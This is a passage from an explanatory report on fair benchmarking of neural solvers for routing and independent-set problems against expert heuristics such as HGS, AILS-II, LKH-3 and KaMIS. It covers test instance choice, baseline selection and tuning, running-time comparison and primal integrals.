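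Feng and colleagues blame the earlier practice of training and testing on maps of the same size. That can't fully explain LEHD's results, because Luo and colleagues trained it on 100-city maps and tested it on maps ten times larger. The layout of the cities probably matters more. In the survey, LEHD with 1,000 rebuilding rounds had a gap of 0.73% on uniform 1,000-city maps, almost exactly the published figure, and 10.9% on library maps with 1,000 to 10,000 cities. Some of that increase comes from the library maps being larger.

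The original paper already contained a sign of this. On 22 TSPLIB maps with more than 1,000 cities, Luo and colleagues reported gaps of 4.1% with rebuilding and 11.3% without it. The 0.72% result is correct only for uniform maps.

LEHD did much better close to its training size. On FrontierCO's easy CVRP set, with 200 to 483 customers, its gap was 1.97%, the smallest of any learned solver there. A network can also be poor at problems smaller than those it trained on. Feng and colleagues used SIL's published CVRP model, which had trained on instances with 1,000 customers, and its gap on the same easy set was 10.9%. In the survey, SIL was also worse on small CVRP instances than on large ones.

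### Learned solvers that lost to crude rules

Ba and colleagues included two simple rules as a minimum standard, nearest neighbour and random insertion. Random insertion picks an unvisited city at random and puts it where it lengthens the tour least. On the five CVRP instances with 1,000 to under 10,000 customers, nearest neighbour beat six of the nine networks that also build routes by choosing the next customer. The other three were ICAM, ReLD and L2R, and only L2R also solved all six larger instances. The table gives the average gaps for L2R and the six networks that lost to nearest neighbour, with the number of instances solved in the largest group in brackets.

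| Solver | 1,000 to under 10,000 customers (5 instances) | 10,000 customers or more (6 instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 15.2% | 11.8% (6) |
| BQ | 20.3% | 41.5% (5) |
| LEHD | 19.2% | 32.8% (2) |
| INViT | 19.0% | 23.9% (5) |
| ELG | 18.5% | 29.4% (2) |
| DGL | 18.0% | 18.7% (5) |
| SIL | 16.1% | 10.8% (6) |
| L2R | 11.6% | 11.1% (6) |

Eleven instances is a small sample, and the averages in the last column cover different subsets, but five of these networks did worse than nearest neighbour in both groups. SIL did worse than nearest neighbour in the middle group and on instances below 1,000 customers, where its gap was 40.0% against 21.2%. On the TSP, L2C-Insert, a network that learns where to insert each city, did worse than random insertion on maps with 1,000 cities or more.

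Some improvement solvers were also worse than nearest neighbour on the largest CVRP instances: LEHD with 1,000 rebuilding rounds, L2C-Insert with 1,000 iterations, and DRHG, which repeatedly removes and rebuilds part of a solution. DRHG was still the best learned solver on the TSP, with an average gap of 1.71% over all 228 maps, compared with 0.03% for LKH-3.

### The case for testing on one kind of instance

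Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that tests like these measure the wrong thing, and that a learned solver should be judged mainly on the distribution it trained on. Routing problems are NP-hard, so in their view it is unrealistic to expect any solver to do well on every kind of instance. Even hand-written heuristics contain assumptions about the instances they will be given. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so it loses some performance on any particular kind of problem when it is made more general.

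They add that this matches how companies work, since a logistics firm serves many of the same customers repeatedly, in combinations that vary with the season. Liu and colleagues give a similar example of a firm that plans daily deliveries in one city and can train a solver on its past problems. That firm doesn't need a solver that also handles drilling problems, but if it expands to a second city with a different layout, it needs one that can cope with unfamiliar instances.

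Thyssens and colleagues also criticise the uniform square, but they argue that it may hide the strengths of learned solvers. When every customer's position and demand is random and independent of the rest, a network has little structure to learn.

The practical part of this argument is stronger than the part about NP-hardness. NP-hardness doesn't rule out a solver that comes very close to optimal on nearly all the instances people care about, and LKH-3's 0.03% gap on 228 varied maps suggests that such a solver exists for the TSP. But a firm with one recurring kind of problem can reasonably ignore performance on everything else, as long as the claim it relies on is limited to that kind of problem.

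### Sampling from a fixed pool of customers

To test their position, Thyssens and colleagues generated a fixed pool of 200, 500 or 10,000 customers and made each instance by drawing 100 of them at random. Training and test instances were different draws from the same pool. Four kinds of layout and several pool sizes gave seven test sets for the TSP and seven for the CVRP, with 128 instances each. The learned solvers were POMO, BQ, NeuOpt and SGBS, which adds a search and some further training to POMO. All solvers had the same time limit of 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per instance, and the gaps are relative to LKH-3 on the TSP and HGS on the CVRP.

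On the TSP, a learned solver beat LKH-3 only once, when BQ was 0.01% better on a pool of 200 clustered customers with a 0.7-second limit. On the CVRP, at least one learned solver beat LKH-3 on six of the seven sets at 0.7 seconds and on three of the seven at 50 seconds. However, HGS was stronger than LKH-3 there, and it beat every learned solver on six of the seven sets at all three time limits.

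The exception was the set with a pool of 10,000 customers laid out like the X set. POMO beat HGS by 2.6% at 0.7 seconds and by 3.9% at 50 seconds, and SGBS beat it by 4.2% at 50 seconds. NeuOpt beat HGS by 2.0% at 50 seconds but was behind at the shorter time limits, although the paper's text reports a win at all three.

These wins look implausibly large. If valid solutions with 4.2% lower cost exist, HGS was on average at least 4.4% above the optimum after 50 seconds, on instances with only 100 customers. In the survey by Ba and colleagues, HGS had an average gap of 0.29% on the 99 smaller X instances, most of which have more than 100 customers. LKH-3 also came within 0.22% of HGS on the disputed set, so two very different expert solvers would have had to miss the same large improvement. A mismatch in the van capacity or the cost calculation seems more likely.

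The explanation based on recurring customers has another weakness. Each customer appears in only 1% of instances when the pool has 10,000 customers, but in half of them when it has 200. If recurrence explained the wins over HGS, those wins should have come from the small pools. Thyssens and colleagues also compared networks trained on the pool with networks trained on fresh instances of the same general layout. In their results, training on the pool gave the smaller gap in 13 of 24 comparisons, which is hardly better than chance.

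The study is still a fair test of the right question for a firm with regular customers. Its results suggest that learned solvers can beat LKH-3 at vehicle routing on familiar instances when given very little time, but they are not convincing evidence that learned solvers beat HGS.

### Instances that cannot separate solvers

If a test set is too easy, every good solver gets nearly the same score. Liu and colleagues tested on 10,000 uniform and 10,000 clustered maps at each of two sizes, 50 and 100 cities. Two expert heuristics, EAX and MAOS, solved all of them to optimality, and LKH's average gap was below 0.005%. A learned solver can at best tie on such maps, and a tie there is weak evidence of how it would do on harder ones. For the same reason, Feng and colleagues left out some real-world graphs with up to 26,475 vertices, which KaMIS could solve within seconds.

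A test set can also be too hard. LEHD failed on all ten of FrontierCO's hard CVRP instances, and two neural solvers for the minimum dominating set problem failed on all twenty hard graphs. Each solver therefore has a gap of 100%, which doesn't show how close it came to succeeding.

Feng and colleagues chose their difficult dominating set graphs by the width of Gurobi's gap. This makes the set harder for Gurobi than a random selection would be, so a rival solver that is weak on other graphs could look competitive on these.

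### Selected subsets and overlapping data

A paper that uses a public library may test on only a small part of it. Ba and colleagues warn that many papers report only certain sizes or particular instances. This choice can change the average gap substantially. Luo and colleagues found that LEHD with rebuilding had an average gap of 0.22% on the 42 TSPLIB instances with up to 500 cities, 4.1% on the 22 with more than 1,000, and 1.5% on all 70. They published every size range, but a paper that gave results for only the first could still truthfully report testing on TSPLIB.

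Selecting a subset is legitimate when the claim is about that subset. *SPACE* (2026) reports how networks trained on instances with 100 customers perform on X-set instances with 500 to 1,000. This selection fits its claim about transfer to larger instances, but would not support a claim about the whole X set.

Test instances should also be absent from the training data. Random generators are very unlikely to produce exact copies, since even a pool of 200 customers allows more than 10^58 different selections of 100. Libraries are riskier because they are small and public. A researcher who keeps adjusting a solver until its TSPLIB results improve has in effect trained on TSPLIB. Language models' training data may also include published solutions. It helps to state the separation clearly. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), for example, states that all its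 CVRPLib test instances are distinct from the synthetic distributions used in training.

Training and test data can also overlap indirectly. In FrontierCO, the generator for the facility location training data was also used in building the collection from which the easy test set was drawn. Even if no instance appears in both, the easy set is closer to the training distribution than the hard routing sets are, so results on it are weaker evidence of generalisation.

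### Matching the instances to the claim

The test instances should be a fair sample of the instances the claim covers, and researchers should fix them before seeing any results. To support a claim to match LKH-3 on the TSP in general, researchers should test one model on whole instance libraries and report results separately for each range of sizes. For a claim about one firm's deliveries, they should use that firm's own problems, preferably from days after the training data ends, and run the expert solver on problems from the same days. If the claim is that a network scales from 100 cities to 1,000, the type of layout should stay the same so that only the size changes.

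Researchers who have only uniform maps to test on should limit their claims to uniform maps. For example, "within 0.72% of optimal on uniform maps of 1,000 cities" describes LEHD's published result well, and a reader with a map of real towns would know not to rely on that figure.

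## Choosing and configuring the expert solvers

Whether a learned solver beats existing methods depends on which methods the researchers ran and how they set them up. On the CVRP, the average gaps of two freely available baseline solvers can differ by a factor of more than 30.

### Beating OR-Tools

Vidal ran eight CVRP heuristics on the 100 X instances, all on the same type of processor. Each ran ten times per instance with a time limit of 2.4 seconds per customer, or 4 minutes on the smallest instance and 40 on the largest. The table gives the average gaps of six of them. The gaps of the other two fell between those of LKH-3 and the 2012 version of HGS.

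| Solver | Average gap |
|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 4.01% |
| LKH-3 | 1.00% |
| HGS, 2012 version | 0.21% |
| FILO, the predecessor of FILO2 | 0.20% |
| SISR | 0.19% |
| HGS, 2020 version | 0.11% |

SISR (slack induction by string removals) repeatedly removes short runs of consecutive customers from neighbouring routes and reinserts them. Accorsi and colleagues reprint the results for HGS, SISR and OR-Tools as an example of how to present a comparison. They also write that most machine-learning papers wrongly count OR-Tools among the best open-source routing solvers. Vidal used the search method that the OR-Tools documentation recommends, so an obviously bad setting doesn't explain OR-Tools' 4.01% gap.

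A learned solver with a 3% gap would beat OR-Tools even though its gap was 27 times that of HGS. In the survey by Ba and colleagues, three learned solvers averaged less than OR-Tools' 4.01% on the 99 X instances with fewer than 1,000 customers: GFACS with local search (2.60%), L2C-Insert with 1,000 iterations (3.21%) and LEHD with 1,000 rebuilding rounds (3.58%). A paper that compared any of them only with OR-Tools could have reported a win, although all three are well behind LKH-3's 1.00%. The two studies used different hardware and time limits, so this comparison is rough, but the gaps probably differ by too much for that to reverse the order.

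### General solvers on routing problems

Other papers compare against a general integer-programming solver such as Gurobi, using a compact model of the routing problem. In a compact model, the number of variables and constraints grows only moderately with the number of customers, whereas VRPSolver's model has a variable for every possible route. Compact models are easy to write but hard to solve. Accorsi and colleagues note that in several papers this approach solved only CVRP instances with about 20 customers, while VRPSolver consistently solves instances with up to 200.

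Gurobi's main difficulty is its weak lower bound. The three customers from the first section live 10, 11 and 12 km along a road and want five crates each, and each van holds ten. The best plan is 44 km long. Fifteen crates fill one and a half vans, and once Gurobi drops the whole-number requirement, a plan can use exactly that many. In a simple compact model that tracks the load on each road, the shortest fractional plan is 34 km. Gurobi then has to raise the bound from 34 to 44 km, largely by splitting the problem into parts. This takes an instant with three customers, but the number of parts can grow very quickly as customers are added.

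Solvers written for routing add the rule that any group of customers needs a whole number of vans. In the example, that rule raises the bound to 44 km before any splitting. Gurobi also generates extra constraints as it runs, but they are general-purpose.

Many compact models also number the vans. There are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to assign ten identical vans to the same ten routes, and each is a separate solution to the model. Unless the solver detects this symmetry, it wastes time on copies of plans it has already ruled out.

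Beating Gurobi on a CVRP with 100 customers is therefore weak evidence of expert performance. Gurobi is a weak baseline for routing, but not for every problem. On the facility location instances in FrontierCO, it far outperformed every learned solver, so it was the right solver to compare against.

### The strongest opponent changes with size

Ba and colleagues ran HGS and AILS-II ten times on each instance, for a third of a second per customer each time. The table compares the two solvers' average gaps with those of SIL with 1,000 rebuilding steps.

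| Customers | Instances | HGS | AILS-II | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 99 | 0.29% | 0.57% | 21.38% |
| 1,000 to under 10,000 | 5 | 3.59% | 1.58% | 8.28% |
| 10,000 or more | 6 | 7.86% | 1.58% | 7.40% |

On the six largest instances, SIL beat HGS in less time (71 minutes on average against 115, though on different hardware), but AILS-II's gap was less than a quarter of SIL's. A paper about large-scale routing that compared SIL only with HGS could accurately report that SIL won and call HGS a leading heuristic, which it is on smaller instances, while leaving out the stronger solver.

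The size at which HGS loses its lead also depends on the time limit. In Vidal's results, HGS is ahead over the whole X set, but on the 17 instances with 700 or more customers SISR already does better, averaging 0.23% to HGS's 0.31%. The *AILS-II* paper used a limit of ten seconds per customer, thirty times that of Ba and colleagues. Under that limit, AILS-II had or tied for the best average result on 71% of the X instances, and HGS on 46%. AILS-II was still weaker than HGS on the smallest instances. Using HGS below 1,000 customers and AILS-II above is a fair rule for short runs, but between about 500 and 1,000 customers it is safer to run both.

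Part of HGS's trouble on large instances may come from its default settings. It starts by generating 100 random solutions and running local search on each before combining any of them. This is quick with 200 customers but could use up much of the time limit with 20,000. A smaller starting population might narrow the difference.

### Settings the designers chose for other sizes

LKH-3 has a similar default, and Ba and colleagues measured its effect. Before LKH-3 searches for a tour, it spends many rounds adjusting a penalty on each city, which helps it pick good candidate sets. The length of the first stage of these adjustments, called the initial period, is half the number of cities by default, or 50,000 rounds for 100,000 cities. Ba and colleagues also ran LKH-3 with a fixed initial period of 1,000 rounds.

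On the 50 TSP maps with 10,000 cities or more, this one change cut the average gap from 0.08% to 0.05%. The average running time fell by roughly a quarter, from about 14,600 seconds to 10,800. On maps with fewer than 1,000 cities, the time rose slightly, from 7.9 to 9.3 seconds, as expected, since 1,000 rounds is more than the default at those sizes.

The change didn't affect any ranking in the survey, since the best learned solver on those large maps had a gap of 4.46%. It would matter more in a paper about speed, such as one reporting that a network comes close to LKH-3's tours in a tenth of the time. If LKH-3 ran with its default settings on very large maps, part of that speed-up would come from preparation that LKH-3 could have skipped. Under a tight time limit, the default could leave LKH-3 with hardly any time to search.

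Ba and colleagues think such problems are common. Their results contradict several earlier claims that learned solvers outperform the leading heuristics, including claims made for SIL and for GenSCO, a diffusion-based TSP solver. They write that many of these studies either chose relatively weak heuristics, which they illustrate with the comparison of HGS with AILS-II, or ran good ones under unfavourable settings, which they illustrate with the LKH-3 experiment. They did not repeat every original comparison, so their explanation is well supported in general but unproven for any particular paper.

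They overstate their case when they say that recent papers on heuristics no longer use HGS as a baseline. The AILS-II paper, which they cite as an example, does compare AILS-II with HGS. HGS remains a strong baseline at the instance sizes it suits.

### A simple greedy rule for independent sets

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) compares learned solvers for the maximum independent set problem with a very strong solver and a very simple one.

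The strong baseline was ReduMIS, the better of the two programs in KaMIS. The simple one was a greedy rule that repeatedly adds the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes it and its neighbours from the graph. On the five overlapping talks from the first section, this rule finds the best answer, A, C and E. Wu and colleagues say that most papers on learned solvers for this problem don't compare against it.

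They used four kinds of graph. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges placed uniformly at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new vertices prefer to attach to vertices that already have many neighbours, as happens in many social networks. RB graphs are generated from a random model of constraint problems and are considered hard for independent sets. The fourth kind was real networks from Reddit discussions and scientific collaborations. For the first two kinds, they varied the size (from 100 to 10,000 vertices) and the density separately, with eight test graphs for each combination.

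The four learned solvers trained on 4,000 graphs, in most cases drawn from the same source as the test graphs, so distribution shift is mostly not an issue. LwD and LTFT build a set step by step and never remove a vertex. LTFT adds one vertex at a time, while LwD can add several at once. DIFUSCO and DiffUCO use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it into a complete set.

KaMIS and the greedy rule each ran on one CPU thread with a limit of 24 hours per graph. KaMIS took at most 75 minutes on graphs with up to 3,000 vertices. The learned solvers each had 96 hours for training on one A100 GPU, except DiffUCO, which had four. Each learned solver and the greedy rule made 20 attempts per graph and kept the best result.

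The table shows the average size of the sets found, so larger is better. A dagger marks results from a model that had not finished training or had trained on different graphs.

| Test graphs | Greedy rule | KaMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, 10 neighbours on average | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 | 311.67 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, 100 neighbours | 60.63 | 66.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 | 63.55† |
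| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, 300 neighbours | 22.25 | 25.75 | 19.12† | 22.62 | 20.88 | 18.36† |
| Erdős–Rényi, 3,000 vertices, 30 neighbours | 451.88 | 493.13 | 473.25 | 449.00 | 413.38 | 459.57† |
| Barabási–Albert, 1,000 vertices, about 30 neighbours | 232.75 | 246.38 | 243.12 | 224.25 | 236.38 | 240.75 |
| RB, 200 to 300 vertices | 19.11 | 20.14 | 16.44 | 18.63 | 18.23 | 19.26 |
| RB, 800 to 1,200 vertices | 39.16 | 42.95 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 38.91 |

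KaMIS leads in every row. The greedy rule beats at least one learned solver in every row, and all four on the larger RB graphs. No learned solver beat KaMIS on any of the random graphs, although several tied with it on easy ones. iSCO, which runs on a graphics processor but involves no learning, came closest to KaMIS and found slightly larger sets on a few small, sparse graphs.

A plausible explanation for LTFT's results is that it mostly learned the greedy rule of picking a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours, which needs no training. Wu and colleagues found that it picked such a vertex in over 85% of its steps on nearly all the Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average of 30 or more neighbours per vertex.

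On the Erdős–Rényi graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average of 30 neighbours per vertex, adding local search afterwards raised DIFUSCO's average independent set size from 413.38 to 442.75. The greedy rule with the same local search reached 456.12, but both results were still well short of KaMIS.

Wu and colleagues ran the learned solvers mostly with default settings, and more tuning might have helped. LwD completed only 1,500 of its planned 20,000 training steps on the densest 1,000-vertex graphs, so its result of 19.12 is a poor guide to what the method can do. However, 96 hours on an A100 is generous compared with about an hour on one processor thread. Neither of these training problems affects the DIFUSCO results or any of the results on RB graphs.

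The study also leaves out very large, very sparse random graphs, the one setting where a learned solver, LwD, had been reported to beat KaMIS. LwD's designers reported that result, but a later benchmark by Böther and colleagues found the two about equal there. The real networks were too easy to be informative. On the Reddit graphs, the greedy rule averaged 350.73 and KaMIS 350.66. For sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs with 300 vertices, the greedy result is 77.50 in the main results but works out at about 91.6 in the appendix. The lower figure is probably an error, and it makes the greedy rule look worse than it was.

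Maria Chiara Angelini and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi had already made the same kind of comparison in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They showed that a graph neural network solver from 2022 did worse than the greedy rule on regular graphs, where every vertex has the same number of neighbours. Wu and colleagues point out that this was the only solver tested, although the title of the 2023 paper refers to modern graph neural networks in general. The 2025 study covers more solvers and more kinds of graph, and in it some learned solvers, LwD in particular, often beat the greedy rule.

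### Are learned solvers meant to win?

Accorsi and colleagues, who work in operations research, describe the aim of machine-learning approaches as versatile tools that need little manual engineering. They still want these tools compared with the best specialist program, because otherwise nobody can tell how much solution quality is lost in exchange for versatility. Defenders of learned solvers can reply that such comparisons miss the point, because a network that gets within 4% on a new problem after a few days' work could be more useful than a specialist program that took years to write.

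The reply has some merit, but the saving in engineering is doubtful for the standard problems. HGS and AILS-II are free to download and use, even commercially, so a firm with a plain CVRP doesn't need to develop either. Expert solvers are also more versatile than the reply implies. Vidal notes that the approach behind HGS has produced excellent results on a wide range of routing problems, and Accorsi and colleagues say much the same of SISR. Many learned solvers, on the other hand, need separate training for each kind of instance, which can take several weeks of computing time, according to Accorsi and colleagues.

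Networks that handle many problems at once are the best argument that learned solvers are versatile. URS, a 2025 model, solves more than 100 variants of vehicle routing. Ba and colleagues are cautious about such networks. Many of them train on a fixed list of features, such as time windows or route-length limits, and can at best handle new combinations of those features. If a firm's drivers need a rest break that isn't on the list, the firm would have to write code again.

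A claim of versatility therefore needs evidence beyond gaps on the standard CVRP, however small those gaps are. Researchers could pick several problem variants that they did not use during development, preferably including some with no strong specialist solver. For each variant, they would record the hours of human work and the computing time, including training, needed to get the learned solver running. They would do the same for an adapted version of HGS and for OR-Tools, which is a sensible comparison because it is also designed to handle many problems with little effort. Reporting solution quality alongside human and computing time would show whether the learned solver offers a better trade-off between them.

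### Three opponents, tuned alike

A paper that claims expert performance should include at least three opponents: a trivial rule, a moderate method that anyone could set up in a day, and the strongest solver available for those instances. These are reasonable choices for three of the problems in this report:

| Problem | Trivial | Moderate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | Nearest neighbour or random insertion | Nearest neighbour, then 2-opt (swapping pairs of edges while the tour gets shorter) | LKH-3 |
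| CVRP | Nearest neighbour | OR-Tools | HGS on smaller instances, AILS-II on larger ones |
| Maximum independent set | The greedy rule | The greedy rule, then local search | KaMIS |

If a learned solver loses to the trivial rule, its training achieved nothing useful on those instances. Beating the moderate method is a meaningful result, but only a comparison with the last column can support a claim to match or beat expert solvers. If a strong solver's code isn't public, researchers can sometimes use a reimplementation. Vidal didn't have access to the original SISR program, so he ran another group's version. He describes its solutions as statistically indistinguishable in quality from the original's.

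Each expert solver should get as much tuning as the new solver. In practice one side usually gets more, even when both are heuristics. AILS-II's designers tried 24 values across four of its parameters, scoring each value on ten runs of all 100 X instances. They then compared AILS-II with HGS on the same instances. HGS has only six main parameters, and the default values of five of them date from 2012. Tuning on the test instances probably improved AILS-II's results on the X set a little. It can't explain AILS-II's large lead on instances with 10,000 customers or more, because the tuning set had no instances that large.

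A learned solver's tuning budget should include its training. If a network trained for four days on one kind of instance, the researchers should be willing to spend a similar amount of computing time tuning the expert solver on the same kind. They should tune under the final test's time limit, because the best settings for a ten-second run can differ from those for an hour-long run. The tuning instances should resemble the test instances but not include any of them.

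Tuning can also make an expert solver worse. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described in the previous section, LKH found the best known tour less often after automatic tuning on generated maps than with its default settings. Researchers should therefore use a separate set of instances to choose between the designers' recommended settings and the tuned ones before the test. If they have time to tune only one expert solver, it should be the strongest.

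## Time limits and hardware

Most heuristics find better solutions when they run for longer, so a gap is hard to interpret without the running time. Ba and colleagues ran the learned solver SIL in two ways on the 50 largest TSP maps in their survey. When the network built each tour once, the gap averaged 11.1% and the time 7 minutes. With 1,000 rebuilding steps, the average gap fell to 4.6% but the average time rose to 82 minutes. The 4.6% gap and the 7-minute time come from different settings, so reporting them together would misrepresent the solver.

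Reporting the running time next to the gap helps but isn't enough, because the times of learned and expert solvers usually aren't directly comparable.

### Why running times are hard to compare

Expert solvers normally run on one thread of an ordinary processor (CPU), carrying out a single sequence of instructions. Neural networks normally run on a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. In FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues gave every solver one CPU core and the neural solvers a GPU as well. They ranked solvers by gap and reported times "for reference only". In the survey, three of the neural solvers had 20 CPU cores in addition to the GPU. One of them, GFACS, took about two and a half hours per map on the maps of 1,000 to under 10,000 cities that it solved. With one core it might have taken far longer.

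A GPU can also work on many instances together, and papers often report the total time for the whole test set. Suppose a network solves 1,000 instances as one batch in 100 seconds, while an expert solver takes one second per instance, or 1,000 seconds in all. The network is ten times faster than one copy of the expert solver, but 20 copies on 20 cores would finish in 50 seconds. The network might also take several seconds to solve a single instance, far longer than its batch average of 0.1 seconds.

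Thyssens, Falkner and colleagues (2023) object in *Routing Arena* that total time mainly measures how well a method runs in parallel, and that researchers have not given expert solvers the same chance to do so. They add that an expert solver with a high iteration limit often finds its final solution to an easy instance within milliseconds and then keeps searching, so most of its total time is wasted.

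Total times also depend on the number of instances, which readers may not notice. When Ba and colleagues followed the usual practice on random maps, the nearest neighbour rule took 6.72 seconds over the test set of 100-city maps and 0.97 seconds over the set of 1,000-city maps. The rule isn't faster on larger maps, so the 100-city set must contain many more maps.

Total time is the right measure for a user who has thousands of instances to solve at once, such as a firm comparing many possible depot sites, each of which needs a routing plan. In that case, the expert solver should get as many CPU cores as the price of the GPU would buy.

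A running time also depends on how the method is programmed. Accorsi and colleagues point out that expert solvers are usually written in fast languages such as C++, while learned solvers typically use Python, which mixes slow interpreted code with fast libraries. They also argue that comparisons should not penalise expert solvers for efficient code. L2C-Insert averaged 92 minutes on the largest CVRP instances it solved when it built each solution once. Ba and colleagues found that its released code considers every unvisited customer at each step, although the paper describes a version that considers only the nearest one. The 92 minutes are useful to someone who plans to run that code, but they are weak evidence about the method.

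Papers usually leave training out of the running time, which is reasonable if the network will solve enough instances afterwards. If training takes 96 hours, the limit from Wu and colleagues described in the previous section, and the trained network then saves 10 seconds per instance, it has to solve 34,560 instances to recover the training time. That would take a firm with 100 instances a day almost a year, and the count starts again if the firm's problems change and it has to retrain. But an hour of training isn't equivalent to an hour of solving, because a firm can train a network over a weekend but may have only a minute to plan its routes in the morning. Researchers should report training time separately instead of adding it to the solving time.

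The textbook chapter *Introduction and Concepts* divides an exact solver's work into three phases: finding a first solution, improving it until it is optimal, and proving that it is optimal. The proof typically takes much longer than finding the solution. Gurobi's average of 308 seconds on FrontierCO's easy facility location instances, for example, includes the proofs, so comparing it with a heuristic's time is unfair to Gurobi because the heuristic doesn't prove optimality.

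### Putting times on a common scale

The simplest remedy is to run every solver on the same machine with the same time limit. *The EURO Meets NeurIPS 2022 Vehicle Routing Competition* (Kool, Bliek et al., 2023) describes a competition in which each team's program ran with one CPU core, one GPU and 32 GB of memory. For the standard version of the problem, deliveries with time windows, the time limit was 3 to 8 minutes depending on instance size, and 5 to 15 minutes in the final.

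Solvers running on identical machines can still use different amounts of hardware, because a program that runs only on the CPU leaves the GPU idle. Access to a GPU gave neural solvers an advantage in this competition, but at least eight of the ten finalists based their solver for the standard version on HGS, probably in part because the organisers had supplied it as a starting point.

If researchers have to use published times from another machine, they can rescale them with PassMark, a public rating of processor speed. Accorsi and colleagues give the example of an Intel Xeon with a single-thread rating of 2277 and an older Core2 Duo with a rating of 594. Since 2277 / 594 = 3.83, 383 seconds on the Core2 Duo count as 100 seconds on the Xeon. The conversion is rough because speed also depends on other components, and it is probably least reliable on very large instances, where a program spends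 much of its time waiting for data from memory.

In *Routing Arena*, Thyssens and colleagues apply the same idea to the time limit. With a reference rating of 2,000, a machine rated 4,000 gets 50 seconds when the nominal limit is 100, and a solution found after 20 seconds counts as found after 40. To include GPUs, they give PassMark's 2D and 3D graphics ratings equal weight and combine them with the CPU rating. The graphics ratings measure how fast a GPU draws rather than how fast it runs a neural network, so a converted GPU time is much less trustworthy than a converted CPU time.

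Accorsi and colleagues suggest also running the learned solver on a single CPU thread. If that takes too long, researchers can report how much the GPU speeds up the network and the network's share of the running time. For example, if a solver takes 10 seconds, 8 of them in the network, and the network would be 50 times slower on one thread, the single-thread time is about 2 + 8 × 50 = 402 seconds. Single-thread times make papers easier to compare, but they shouldn't replace GPU times, because nobody would run the solver on one thread in practice.

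For exact solvers, Accorsi and colleagues recommend an extra column with the time at which the solver found its last solution, which leaves out the time then spent proving optimality. But a user can't stop the solver at that moment, because they don't yet know whether a better solution will follow. The figure can also mislead when improvements are tiny. A solver that reaches a gap of 0.02% after 10 seconds and 0.019% after 3,500 has a time to last improvement of 3,500 seconds.

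Researchers who report the time a solver takes to find its best solution should do so for every solver. Ba and colleagues report this time for the expert solvers but the whole running time for the learned ones. That favours the expert solvers, because a learned solver that finds its final tour halfway through is still recorded as taking the full running time.

Time limits proportional to instance size suit collections with both small and large instances. Ba and colleagues gave the expert CVRP solvers a third of a second per customer, so an instance with 300 customers gets 100 seconds and one with 30,000 gets almost three hours. A fixed limit would be too long for the first or far too short for the second. However, not every solver's running time grows in proportion to instance size, so a proportional limit can still favour some solver designs over others.

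Another option is to compare what the runs cost. Feng and colleagues note that neural solvers are more expensive to deploy than classical ones because they need GPUs and much more memory. If a GPU machine cost $1 an hour and a CPU core 5 cents, an expert solver should get 200 seconds on one core, or 10 seconds on 20 cores, for every 10 seconds the neural solver runs on the GPU. Companies care about cost, but prices vary between providers and change over time, and a rented GPU that sits idle most of the day costs far more per instance than one in constant use. Researchers can instead compare energy use, which doesn't depend on rental prices, but they have to measure it for the whole machine, including the idle parts.

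### Plotting the gap against time

Even on identical hardware, testing a solver at a single time limit shows its gap at only one moment of the run. An anytime curve shows the gap of the best solution found so far throughout the run. The curve drops in a step each time the solver finds a better solution. A network that builds one tour and stops has no solution until the tour is complete, and its gap stays constant after that.

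A simpler chart gives each solver one point, with its average time on one axis and its average gap on the other. In an illustration by Accorsi and colleagues, solver D has a gap of 0.40% after 1.5 minutes and solver B a gap of 0.50% after 12.5 minutes. D is better on both measures, so there is no reason to use B. Solver C has a gap of 0.20% after 45 minutes, so the choice between C and D depends on how long the user can wait.

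*Introduction and Concepts* describes the weaknesses of the simplest ways to summarise a solver's performance in one number. The time to the first solution does not reflect quality. In 23 of the 87 instances of one standard benchmark, setting every variable to its lowest value, or every variable to its highest, gives a valid but usually worthless solution. The time to the optimal solution does not account for nearly optimal solutions that the solver found much earlier. The time to reach a certain gap, such as 1%, depends on an arbitrary threshold.

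The primal integral uses the whole curve. Achterberg, Berthold and Hendel, in *Rounding and Propagation Heuristics for Mixed Integer Programming*, introduced it, and Berthold, in *Measuring the impact of primal heuristics*, used it to compare five leading solvers for mixed integer programs. Let p(t) be the primal gap of the best solution at time t, with p(t) = 100% until the solver has a solution. The primal integral up to a time limit T is the area under this curve:

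P(T) = ∫ p(t) dt, with t running from 0 to T

The gap changes in steps over time, so the area under its curve is the sum of each gap value times the number of seconds it lasted. Dividing this area by the run time T gives the average gap, which is also the expected gap if the solver is stopped at a uniformly random moment.

Suppose two solvers run for 100 seconds. Solver A reaches a primal gap of 5% after 10 seconds and 1% after 60. Solver B reaches 8% after one second and never improves.

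A: 10 × 100% + 50 × 5% + 40 × 1% = 10 + 2.5 + 0.4 = 12.9 seconds

B: 1 × 100% + 99 × 8% = 1 + 7.92 = 8.9 seconds

A smaller integral is better, so B ranks ahead of A, although B's final gap is 8% and A's is 1%. Over the whole run, A's average gap is 12.9% and B's is 8.9%.

Ten seconds of A's 12.9-second primal integral come from the period before it had any solution. A could first print a crude tour after 0.1 seconds, with a primal gap of 20%, which is about what nearest neighbour achieves on the TSP. Its integral would then fall to 5.0 seconds, and A would win easily with the same final solution. The result also depends on the time limit. If neither solver improved after 100 seconds, A would have the smaller integral for any limit above about 157 seconds.

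The integral suits a user who may need an answer at any moment. Someone with a fixed deadline should compare the gaps at that deadline. For a limit between 1 and 10 seconds, only B has a solution, and from 10 seconds on A is better.

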